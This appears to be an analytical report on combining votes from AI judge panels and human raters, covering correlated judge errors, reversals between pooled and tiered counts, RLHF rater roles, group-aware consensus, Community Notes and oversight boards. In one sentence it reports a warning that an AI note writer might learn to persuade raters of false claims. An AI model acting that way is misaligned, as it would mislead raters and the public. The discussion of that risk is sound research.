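Grouping judges by family can help if members of a family share errors that other families do not make. Suppose a panel has five judges from one family and two from each of two others. Judges from the same family always agree, and each family is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

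In a pooled vote, the family of five always decides the verdict, so the verdict is right 70% of the time. If each family has one vote, the verdict is right when at least two of the three families are right, and the probability of that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%.

The two counts differ when both small families oppose the large one, which happens on 21% of questions. The small families are right in this disagreement on 14.7% of all questions and wrong on 6.3%, which accounts for the whole gain of 8.4 points. Each reversal overturns a 5–4 majority whose five votes all come from the large family and reflect a single opinion.

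Real families are less uniform, so in the next table each family votes as a block on only a share of the questions, and its members judge the rest independently. Every judge is still right 70% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties within a pair.

| Share of questions on which a family votes as a block | Pooled vote | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
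| 50% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 78.4% |

Giving each family one vote becomes the more accurate rule once families vote as a bloc on about a third of questions. Below that rate, it discards useful disagreement within the large family.

The judges in Kohli's study appear to be well below this point. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. If we set aside the errors that all families share, this difference corresponds to same-family judges voting as a block on only about 8% of questions. The estimate is rough because the panel had just two same-family pairs. The gap in correlation was larger on RewardBench, about 0.11, but still modest.

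On MNLI, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined judges from different model families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine.

A low effective number of judges therefore does not by itself justify grouping them by family. In the invented panel, a third of the 36 pairs always agree and the rest are uncorrelated, so φ is one third and the effective number is 2.45. The real panels have similar effective numbers, but in the invented panel all the correlation is within families, where grouping can remove it.

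Even judges of quite different design can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three newer language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed list of answers. On Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of graded items, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from how often they gave that answer elsewhere. Human raters had disagreed about most of those 84 items, which may explain part of the overlap. For a second model of Jev's type, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate 48%.

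### How often one vote decides

A developer could try to reduce shared errors by replacing one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested this on code. Seven AI judges voted on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, without running it. The result of running a fifth of the program's tests then replaced the vote of one judge chosen at random.

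Replacing one judge changes the count by at most one vote, so it can change the verdict only when the panel splits 4–3. The panel split this way on 16.2% of programs. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on those programs and did not change on the rest, so overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. On votes decided by one ballot, the gain was similar with nine judges (10.4 points) and larger on a harder set of programming problems (23.3 points).

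Close votes were the most likely to be wrong. The panel was right on only 62.1% of the 4–3 votes, but these accounted for just 199 of its 569 errors. In the other 370, at least five of the seven judges were wrong, so replacing any one judge could not have corrected the result.

The effective number averages over all the programs, so it did not show an improvement confined to a sixth of them. It went from 2.61 to 2.57, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

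The partial test run that replaced a judge could miss a bug but never reject a correct program, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests. Other evidence may lack this advantage. The partial run alone was right 87.6% of the time, and the best single judge 87.2%. The panel that included the partial run was right only 85.6% of the time, even when the run always replaced a judge on the winning side.

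In a tiered vote, replacing one judge can change the verdict even when the pooled vote is not close. Suppose nine judges vote 6–3 for "yes", with three, two and one yes-votes in three panels of three. If one yes-vote in the second panel changes to "no", the tiered verdict becomes "no", although "yes" still leads the pooled vote 5–4. A developer therefore needs the counts within each panel, as well as the total, to know whether one vote could be decisive.

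Close votes are common in small panels. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), three judges check whether an AI system's answer about an office document contains each claim on a list written by experts. The three possible pairs of judges disagree on 11.1%, 14.0% and 22.0% of claims, leaving the remaining judge to break the tie. Shaik and colleagues take this as evidence that all three judges are needed.

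The same figures imply that GPT-5.4 could nearly replace the panel, because its verdict alone would match the panel's on more than 98% of claims. In every split vote, one judge disagrees with each of the other two, so the split is counted in two of the three percentages. The panel therefore splits on half their sum, or about 24% of claims. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagree on 22.0% of claims, and GPT-5.4 casts the deciding vote on all of those. The other two judges therefore outvote GPT-5.4 on only about 1.6% of claims.

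This happens because the judges differ mainly in how strict they are. Claude passes 63.5% of claims, GPT-5.4 passes 53.6% and Gemini passes 41.7%. When Gemini passes a claim, the other two usually do too, and when Claude fails one, so do the others. A majority vote among such judges therefore almost always matches the verdict of the middle judge, here GPT-5.4. Using a panel avoids the risk of choosing an unusually strict or lenient judge, but it is little better than using the middle judge alone.

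### Outvoting the judge who noticed a problem

A panel can also discard a correct warning. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied AI judges that checked factual claims against supplied evidence. A judge could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

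The dataset's annotators labelled the evidence as conflicting for 150 of the claims, but the panel chose "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of them. Xu had data on all three judges' votes for 27 of these errors. The judges were unanimous in 14. In the other 13, or 48%, two judges outvoted a third that had chosen neither label. With so few cases, the true share of split votes could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 66%.

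Xu also tried a rule that reports a conflict whenever any judge does. These errors fell from 28 to 15, a drop equal to the number of outvoted judges. But among 100 claims with one-sided evidence, correct verdicts fell from 78 to 67, because one mistaken judge could now prevent a correct verdict.

This trade-off looks better in the experiment than it would in ordinary use, because Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims. In the development portion of the original dataset, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting, while 427 are clearly supported or refuted. At the experiment's rates, the rule would correct about five verdicts on the conflicting claims and turn about 47 correct verdicts on the clearly supported or refuted claims into errors. The rule makes sense only for a developer who considers a missed conflict much worse than a false alarm.

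No counting rule can correct the 14 unanimous errors, but asking the judges a different question might. In a separate test, Xu asked individual judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. At least for these two judges, many of the errors seem to arise when they turn the evidence into a verdict, a problem that more votes on the same question would not address.

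### Panels, single judges and averages

If judges share most of their errors, the best one may do better alone than the panel. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with four judges, three language models and Jev, on nine sets of responses that people had graded, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. They combined the three models' verdicts by taking the median grade, or the majority on yes-or-no criteria, and compared the result with the most accurate of the four judges.

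The combined verdict never beat the best judge. Across nine sets, it tied on one and trailed on the others by 0.2 to 12.8 points, with a statistically clear gap on three. The comparison favours the single judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best one for each set using the same data. The small gaps could therefore disappear if a developer had to choose a judge in advance.

The largest gap was on essays by people learning English, which all the judges graded more harshly than human raters did. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human grade 30% of the time, the other two language models about 15%, and the median of the three only 17%. When two judges share a bias, the median tends to share it too, even if the third judge is closer to the truth.

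If three judges give scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 but the mean is 0.67, because the mean gives the third judge some influence. The choice between the two rules can change scores considerably. In the legal-consultation test *DLawBench*, where scores run from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.035 to 0.066, depending on which part of the consultation the judges were scoring, and by as much as 0.33.

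*DLawBench* does not show which rule is more accurate, or whether switching rules would change its ranking of models. Differences on individual consultations could largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of them. But the benchmark's rule depends on which company made the model under test. The benchmark excludes any judge from the same company, so models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get the mean of two judges' scores, while models from other companies normally get the median of three.

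On legal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 0.435 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.433. On this measure, the mean and median of three judges' scores differ by an average of 0.038 per consultation, so even a slight tendency for one rule to give higher scores could change the order of these models.

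## When should a count by groups be allowed to overrule the pooled majority?

A reversal is an error only if the pooled majority was the right standard, which depends on why the developer asked people to vote. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three possible roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence, or holding authority over how the system behaves. Developers seldom say which role they have in mind.

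### What the raters are there to do

Some raters are hired to apply the designers' judgment because the designers have no time to review every response themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Coyne points out that designers in this position have no reason to defer to raters who they think got a case wrong. Neither the pooled majority nor the tiered verdict has authority of its own here, so if the two conflict, the designers can settle the matter by labelling the response themselves.

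When raters provide evidence, it may be about a fact or about what a community thinks. For a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, the better count is the one that is right more often, usually the pooled one if evaluators are independent and equally accurate. For a community's views, Coyne recommends feeding the share of raters who hold each view into the reward model, not a single verdict. If 55% of people find a joke offensive, that share is what the developer wanted to measure, and a reversal can occur only if the developer has reduced it to a verdict.

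Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Members of a group that a response would hurt may notice a harm that outsiders miss, so five raters who see it could be better evidence than 50 who don't. This is a reason to listen to particular people about particular harms, but not to give every group an equal vote on everything.

Raters have authority if who they are gives the developer reason to follow their decision, even when the developer disagrees with it. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowd worker has no such authority, but a random or representative sample of the public might, provided the developer has agreed to follow its decisions. When raters have this authority, majority rule is the usual starting point. But it is chosen for its fairness, and a rule that protects groups can be defended on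 the same grounds.

The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column adds what each role implies for a reversal.

| Question | Role of the raters | Standard for judging a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | What the designers would choose |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The correct answer |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about preferences | The share of the community that objects |
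| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | A fair procedure |

Some of these roles cannot be combined. Coyne considers extension and authority inconsistent, because developers who drop raters for disagreeing with them cannot present the result as the public's decision. Likewise, developers who run both counts and keep the more convenient one are extending their own judgment, however they describe the result. Coyne warns that such mislabelling can make responsibility for harm appear to pass from the developer to the raters.

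Unclear instructions can lead raters to judge by different standards. A rater who has to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If one panel mostly applies company policy and another mostly applies personal opinion, the panels have answered different questions, and neither the pooled count nor the count by groups means much.

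### Whose majority is it?

Even where raters hold authority, the public's majority is the one that matters, and the majority in a pool of raters may differ from it. Conitzer and colleagues list Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the usual sources of raters. People who take piecework online are not a random sample of any population, and the pool's make-up reflects who was available at the price offered.

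Suppose two groups each make up half of a population, but one of them supplies 80 of the 100 raters. A response with 60% support in that group and 30% in the other wins the pooled vote with 54%, although only 45% of the population would support it. Giving each rater from the under-recruited group four times the weight of the others corrects this. It overrules the pooled majority in order to give each member of the population equal weight.

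In this example, the weighted figure of 45% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way because only 20 raters represent half the population. The developer would do better to recruit more raters from that half. Weighting by population share also differs from giving groups equal weight, which produces the right figure here only because the groups are equally large.

Even a careful survey can leave people out. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company did not track it. The researchers also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without the screen produced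 poor data. They thought the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and some of them would also have been affected by the chatbot's rules.

### Group-aware consensus

Huang and colleagues did not choose the rules by a pooled vote. Participants proposed statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, using an online tool called Polis. Software then placed each person on a two-dimensional map according to his or her votes, and sorted nearby people into opinion groups. Each statement received a group-aware consensus score, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree:

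GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

A statement scores 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group rejects it unanimously. This scoring is meant to guard against a "tyranny of the majority". The next table applies the formula to 100 people in two groups.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 80 | 90% | 60% |
| Group of 20 | 10% | 60% |
| All 100 people | 74% | 60% |
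| Product of the group shares | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The pooled vote favours statement 1 by 14 people, but the product puts statement 2 far ahead because only two of the small group's 20 members back statement 1. One more supporter in the small group would add 0.045 to statement 1's score, 36 times as much as one more supporter in the large group. The small group does not have a complete veto, since the scores would be level if eight of its members backed statement 1.

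For the public constitution, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. There were two opinion groups, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each, and about 85% in each if both groups agreed equally.

The groups made up roughly 65% and 35% of the participants. If votes came from them in that proportion, a statement with unanimous support in the larger group and 72% support in the smaller would just miss the cut-off, despite 90% support overall. In that case, no statement could pass with less than about 82% overall. At this cut-off, the rule could exclude a statement that a large majority wanted, but it could not admit one that most people rejected. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority, which is half right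 because majority support was necessary but not sufficient.

Two of the excluded statements opposed each other, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution doesn't address the question. This omission is not neutral, because the model will still answer users who ask about it, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

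The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 and passes with two groups, but scores 0.66 and fails with four. Splitting one group into two like-minded halves makes its opinion count twice. The choice of how many groups to use therefore determines how much protection each group gets.

It is hard to know how much the group-aware rule mattered in practice. Most statements were not divisive (the median gap between "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points), so a pooled vote would probably have picked many of the same ones. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, on all nine dimensions tested, and did equally well at language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on statements chosen by pooled vote, so these results can't be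 credited to the group-aware rule.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts, requires agreement across viewpoints without sorting people into groups at all. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

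μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is the user's own leniency. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note's slant matches the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the original version, a note appeared publicly if i_n reached 0.40.

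Suppose that, for the two statements, the 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and the 20 have viewpoint −1, ignoring leniency. The first statement's support of 90% and 10% fits a common level of 50% with a viewpoint effect of plus or minus 40 points. The second statement's support of 60% on both sides fits a common level of 60% with no viewpoint effect. The second therefore gets the higher score, however many raters favour the first. The real algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for the viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much support as it can to viewpoint before raising i_n.

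A good reason to distrust the raw majority here is that raters choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues point out that people who follow a post's author are much more likely to rate notes on it. The majority on any one note therefore partly reflects who follows the post's author.

The researchers also compared the method with an earlier rule that displayed a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the new method's notes more helpful than the earlier rule's by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. The 41% figure is probably too high, since the researchers used the same survey, with only 38 notes, to pick the best of several algorithms.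 A later survey that included some lower-scoring notes found a reduction of 26%.

Requiring broad agreement means that most notes never appear. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share at 10.9%. The requirement also lets an organised faction try to block a note by rating it unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to do this to a note that had already earned "helpful" status. The note lost that status about a day later. The timing does not prove that the campaign worked. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals. The 84% rule was open to the same tactic, so this is a weakness of demanding near-consensus in general.

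Meta based its own version on X's algorithm. Under that system, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), contributors must find a note helpful, and those who have usually disagreed must agree about it. Meta now measures helpfulness and consensus separately and combines them into one score.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed extending the use of cross-viewpoint agreement from choosing notes to training the AI systems that write them. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the expected value of i_n would serve as the reward. They warned that the AI writer might settle on a bland, inoffensive style or learn to persuade raters of false claims.

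X now runs a similar system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer built partly on a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes shown publicly. Human ratings still decide which notes appear, but the writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A few early raters can therefore cause a note to be deleted before people with other viewpoints have seen it.

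A field test of a different AI writer shows why the viewpoint breakdown is worth keeping, since a single average would have hidden a large difference between groups. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, collected 108,169 ratings of AI and human notes on X and report that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. When they sorted raters into three groups, the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

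### A panel of five and the full board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Its tiers mainly divide the work, and no group is guaranteed more than one seat. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), five members hear a standard case. The administration assigns them at random where it can, and at least one must come from the region the content mainly affects. The panel aims for consensus but can decide by majority, and nobody may abstain. All board members then review the draft. They cannot replace the panel's verdict with their own, but a majority of them can send the case to a new panel.

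Three people can therefore decide a case differently from how most of the board would have, if the other members don't object. Suppose the board has 21 members, and nine would restore a post while 12 would not. Ignoring the regional seat, a random panel of five has a majority for restoring it 35% of the time. If the full board objects and five different members hear the case again, the chance that both panels side with the minority is about 8%. Full-board review therefore removes most of these reversals, provided the other members object.

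The full board does not vote on every case. The panel alone votes on urgent cases, which the board must finish within 30 days, and on summary decisions, where Meta has already admitted its mistake. For policy advice, the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) requires a simple majority of the panel and then a simple majority of the full board. So the board's recommendations, which Meta may decline, need the full board's active approval, while its binding rulings on individual posts stand unless a majority opposes them. This makes some sense, because advice on policy affects far more posts than one ruling does.

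### One vote per country

The European Artificial Intelligence Board deliberately departs from equal weight for each person by having one representative for each of the 27 member states, regardless of population. It advises the European Commission and member states on applying the EU's AI Act. The Act requires a two-thirds majority of the representatives to adopt the Board's rules of procedure, and leaves those rules to set out how other votes work.

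A simple majority of the EU's 27 states would be 14. On 2024 population figures, the 14 smallest have about 52 million of the EU's 449 million people, or 12%. Even two thirds of the states could represent only 21%. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, usually guards against this with a double majority. At least 55% of the states (15 of them) must be in favour, and they must contain at least 65% of the population. The one exception is that a group of fewer than four states can't block a law, even if it contains more than 35% of the population.

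| Rule | States needed | Smallest share of the population they can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | 14 | 12% |
| Two thirds of states | 18 | 21% |
| Council's double majority | 15 | 65%, or 53% if only three states oppose |

The 53% applies when Germany, France and Italy oppose a law and every other state supports it. All these figures count a state's whole population as agreeing with its representative. If only a bare majority agreed in each state, half as many people could be in favour, and 14 states could carry a vote with the support of about 6% of the EU's population.

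The double majority prevents a count of states from approving a law opposed by states with most of the population, but a small minority can still block one. The 13 smallest states, with just under 10% of the population, can defeat a law that the other 90% want. With the nine raters in three panels, a rule requiring a majority of both raters and panels would have rejected the response, since only four of the nine raters approved it. Like a supermajority requirement, such a rule favours the status quo, so it suits a safety check better than a choice between two policies.

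Equal votes for states on the AI Board are easier to defend than equal votes for rater groups would be. The states existed before the Board, have governments that answer to their own voters, and agreed to the arrangement by treaty and legislation. Opinion groups created by a clustering program did not exist beforehand, have no representatives who answer to them, and have not agreed to be counted this way.

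### Equal weight and permanent minorities

The argument for the pooled count is that it treats people as equals. In the 100-person case, choosing statement 2 over statement 1 leaves 14 more people without the statement they agree with, and any rule that does this must give some people's votes more weight than others'. Such a rule must also define the groups, and it protects only the minorities that its grouping recognises. For example, if disabled people made up a tenth of each opinion group, they could be outvoted in both while a group-aware score still showed broad agreement.

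The argument for counting by groups is that a small group's members can have equal weight on each question and still have no influence on the results. Coyne notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on the losers when there are many votes on different issues, because they can expect to win some of them. Suppose a group with 20 members and a group with 80 vote on 50 questions, and every vote splits 80 to 20. If opinions are unrelated to group membership, members of both groups are on the winning side about 80% of the time. If the groups always oppose each other, the small group loses all 50 votes. The pooled totals are the same in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by checking how often each group wins across many questions.

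A group that always loses can also be helped without overruling the majority. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that select several answers to represent the voters as well as possible, and a model could then list those answers in a single response. On a contested political question, that would let the 20 see their view stated without taking anything from the 80. This does not help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model may use a certain word. The developer then has to disappoint someone, and it matters what each side stands to lose. Twenty people who object to a slur against them have a much better claim to overrule the other 80 than 20 people who dislike exclamation marks.

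## How can a pipeline avoid reversals nobody intended?

A developer can prevent most unintended reversals by keeping the vote counts that panels normally discard. If the counts are unavailable, careful weights, random panels and a second count can lower the risk or at least reveal a reversal. The table lists the steps in the order a developer would take them.

| Step | What it removes | Main cost | Support |
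|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whose majority counts | Doubt about which reversals are errors | Disagreement at the start | Argument |
| Pass counts instead of verdicts | Lost margins and unequal weights | A little more data, less privacy | Proved by arithmetic |
| Weight verdicts, if there are no counts | Part of the effect of unequal sizes | Records of past votes | Partly proved, partly simulated |
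| Draw panels at random, in advance | Clustering and manipulation | No grouping by expertise | Exact probabilities |
| Count both ways and review | Unnoticed reversals | Reviewers' time | Calculated from assumptions |
| Use a robust lottery for several options | Neglect of the worst-served group | May overrule the majority | Proved, and measured on model rankings |

### Decide whose majority counts

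The developer should write down whose majority the system will follow before anyone votes. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) observes that "nobody writes down the rule" for combining people's preferences. RLHF combines them by fitting a reward model to the labels, and federated training combines them through repeated updates. Unless someone has decided which count should win, nobody can call a reversal an error.

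The written rule should cover who is in the pool, how much each vote weighs, and how to treat ties and abstentions. Lahrach and Merlin added up the votes in the French local elections in four ways and found dozens of reversals with each, but only seven cases were reversals under all four. A developer who settled such details after seeing the ballots could make many reversals appear or vanish.

If a count by groups is supposed to overrule the majority, the pipeline's designers should write that into the rule. The next steps apply when the pooled majority should win.

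### Pass counts instead of verdicts

Suppose 21 evaluators sit in three panels of different sizes.

| | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 7 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Panel of 5 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Panel of 9 | 1 | 8 | no |
| Sum of the counts | 8 | 13 | no |

Counting the panels' verdicts gives "yes" by two to one. If each panel instead passes on its yes and no totals, the next stage adds them up and gets "no" by 13 to 8, as in a pooled vote. This works for any panel sizes and any number of tiers, provided each evaluator sits on only one panel, because grouping the votes doesn't change their sum.

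Every panel has to report its count, though. If the panel of nine reported only "no", it could have had from zero to four yes-votes. The total for "yes" could then be from 7 to 11 out of 21, so either side could have won. A missing count from the panel of five would not matter, since "yes" could have at most ten votes in total. A developer can calculate this range and ask for the missing count only when it could change the result.

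The extra data is negligible for a yes-or-no question. When evaluators compare several responses, each panel should pass on the count for every pair, so four responses require six counts.

A pipeline that uses rubrics must store each evaluator's overall verdict as well as the counts for each criterion, because the counts alone don't determine the overall vote. In the earlier rubric example, each of three criteria passed by 3–2, but the evaluators' overall verdict was "fail" by 3–2. If three evaluators had passed the response on everything and two had failed it on everything, the criterion counts would have been the same, but the overall verdict would have been "pass".

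### Share counts without exposing votes

A count can reveal how people voted, most obviously when a panel is unanimous. In federated training, groups may also be unwilling to show their results to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a way for a server to compute a total without access to the individual numbers. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its own figure and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum.

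Here the three panels send their yes-votes this way, keeping only the last two digits of each result. The masks are 37, 58 and 15.

| | Yes-votes | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 7 | 4 | +37, +58 | 99 |
| Panel of 5 | 3 | −37, +15 | 81 |
| Panel of 9 | 1 | −58, −15 | 28 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 208, which becomes 8 |

The server obtains the total of eight yes-votes, but each number it receives looks random on its own. If a participant drops out before sending its number, its masks no longer cancel. The full protocol therefore also gives the other participants encrypted pieces of each secret, which they can use to repair the total. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), such a protocol less than doubles communication and still works if up to a third of the devices drop out.

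The method can handle lists of numbers, so each panel could send its number of yes-votes, its size, and a 1 if its verdict is "yes". The totals would show that "yes" has 8 of 21 votes but won two of three panels, so the server could detect the reversal without seeing any single panel's result.

The protection fails if any two of the three panels pool what they know, because they can then work out the third's count from the total. *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* (2019) notes that practical versions typically assume participants follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data. Masks also hide false reports, so without a further check, a panel of five could claim ten yes-votes.

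Hiding each group's score also limits which rules a pipeline can use. The adaptive rule that Srewa and colleagues tested, for example, needs those scores separately. A server that receives only a masked total could calculate a pooled average if groups also sent their sizes, but it could not apply the adaptive rule.

### Weight verdicts when counts are unavailable

Sometimes a panel reports only its verdict, perhaps because it is an outside body with its own confidentiality rules. The developer must then decide how much weight to give each verdict.

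The best-known answer is to weight each panel's verdict in proportion to the square root of the panel's size. It comes from Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 considered how to weight nations' votes in the successor to the League of Nations. *Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union* (Merlin, 2013) sets out the argument. If everyone votes by coin toss, one member of a panel of 25 can decide its verdict only when the other 24 split evenly, which happens 16% of the time. In a panel of 101, the chance is 8%. For every evaluator to have the same influence on the final result, the larger panel's verdict needs about twice the weight of the smaller one's, although the larger panel has four times as many members.

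Equal influence is a different aim from avoiding reversals, but a related theorem by Barberà and Jackson comes closer to addressing reversals. As Le Breton, Lepelley and colleagues explain it in *Le mécanisme optimal de vote au sein du conseil des représentants* (2017), each panel's verdict should be weighted by the winning side's expected lead in that panel. The expected lead in effect replaces the actual margin, which the verdict leaves out.

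| Expected lead, in votes | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss votes | 4 | 8 |
| Any share from 0% to 100% equally likely | 13 | 51 |

If members vote as if by coin toss, the square-root rule applies again, but if members of the same panel tend to lean the same way, panels' weights should be roughly proportional to their size. Le Breton and colleagues call the square-root formula extremely fragile for this reason. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach a similar conclusion about equal influence when panels choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, instead of voting yes or no.

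Merlin considers the model with shared leanings more realistic than the one with independent votes, citing an analysis of fifty years of American elections that rejects the assumption of independence. A developer with records of past votes could avoid choosing between the models by weighting each panel by its average lead in those votes. The theorem supports this weighting if panels vote independently of one another and neither answer has an advantage, but these conditions hold only roughly for raters who read the same response.

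The theorem's weights minimise the average size of the majority's defeat, counting cases without a reversal as zero. The theorem does not establish which weights minimise the number of reversals, a question Le Breton and colleagues describe as largely open. Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues show in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* that the square-root rule sometimes fails to minimise that number, even when everyone votes by coin toss.

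This failure occurs, for example, when three panels have 68%, 16% and 16% of the evaluators. Their square-root weights are in the ratio 8.2:4:4, so the largest panel outweighs the other two together and decides every result. A formula in *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2003) gives a 19.1% chance of a reversal when the largest panel decides alone, compared with 17.9% when the three verdicts count equally. The increase is small, and if the two smaller panels are equal in size, it occurs only when the largest has between about 67% and 71% of the evaluators. With three panels, the exact weights don't matter unless one panel can outweigh or tie with the other two.

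With more panels, weights make a modest difference. Feix and colleagues simulated a million votes with uniform shares for five panels, the largest about three times the size of the smallest. Equal weights produced reversals about 19% of the time, and the best weights, which were close to proportional to panel size, produced them 16% of the time. In a similar coin-toss simulation with more unequal panels, square-root weights lowered the rate from 21.5% to just under 20%. Feix and colleagues conjecture that proportional weights are best for the uniform model and square-root weights for the coin-toss model, but they compared only weights based on a power of panel size.

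Making the panels equal in size is simpler, since equal weights then satisfy both rules. If three panels have 50%, 40% and 10% of the evaluators and their verdicts count equally, the chance of a reversal is about 18% with coin-toss voting and 20% with uniform shares. With equal panels, it falls to 16% and 12.5% respectively. For the French elections, Lahrach and Merlin similarly suggest either giving each canton seats in proportion to its population or replacing the system with proportional representation. Proportional weights alone would not remove the problem, because the panel verdicts would still leave out the margins.

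### Draw panels at random, before the votes

Random assignment prevents an organiser from packing opponents into a few panels, and it means like-minded evaluators cluster there only by chance. Reversals can still happen, but the earlier probability calculations apply, so the developer knows how many to expect.

The developer should save the list of evaluators and the random draw before sending out any responses, so that an auditor can repeat the draw. If every panel needs a particular kind of expert, the developer can randomly assign one such expert to each panel, then randomly assign everyone else. Drawing new panels for each batch would also keep one unlucky arrangement from affecting thousands of decisions.

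The drawback of random assignment is that panels no longer represent any particular group. A developer who wants one vote per profession, or one per family of AI judges, has to give up random assignment and should be able to justify that choice without knowing the results.

### Count both ways and review close cases

A pipeline that stores individual ballots can calculate both the pooled and the tiered verdict, and send a case for further review if they differ or if the pooled lead is small. The French data support checking small leads. In elections with a gap of one percentage point or less, between 23% and 73% of results were reversals, depending on how Lahrach and Merlin added up the votes.

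To estimate the workload, suppose 25 evaluators in five random panels of five vote on each of 10,000 responses. One column of the table assumes that every level of support among evaluators is equally common. The other assumes that evaluators are evenly divided on every response, as they might be if the developer sent them only borderline cases.

| Send to review if | Every level of support equally common | Evenly divided evaluators |
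|---|---|---|
| The two verdicts differ | 408 | 1,532 |
| They differ, or the lead is one vote | 905 | 3,538 |
| They differ, or the lead is at most three votes | 1,569 | 5,831 |

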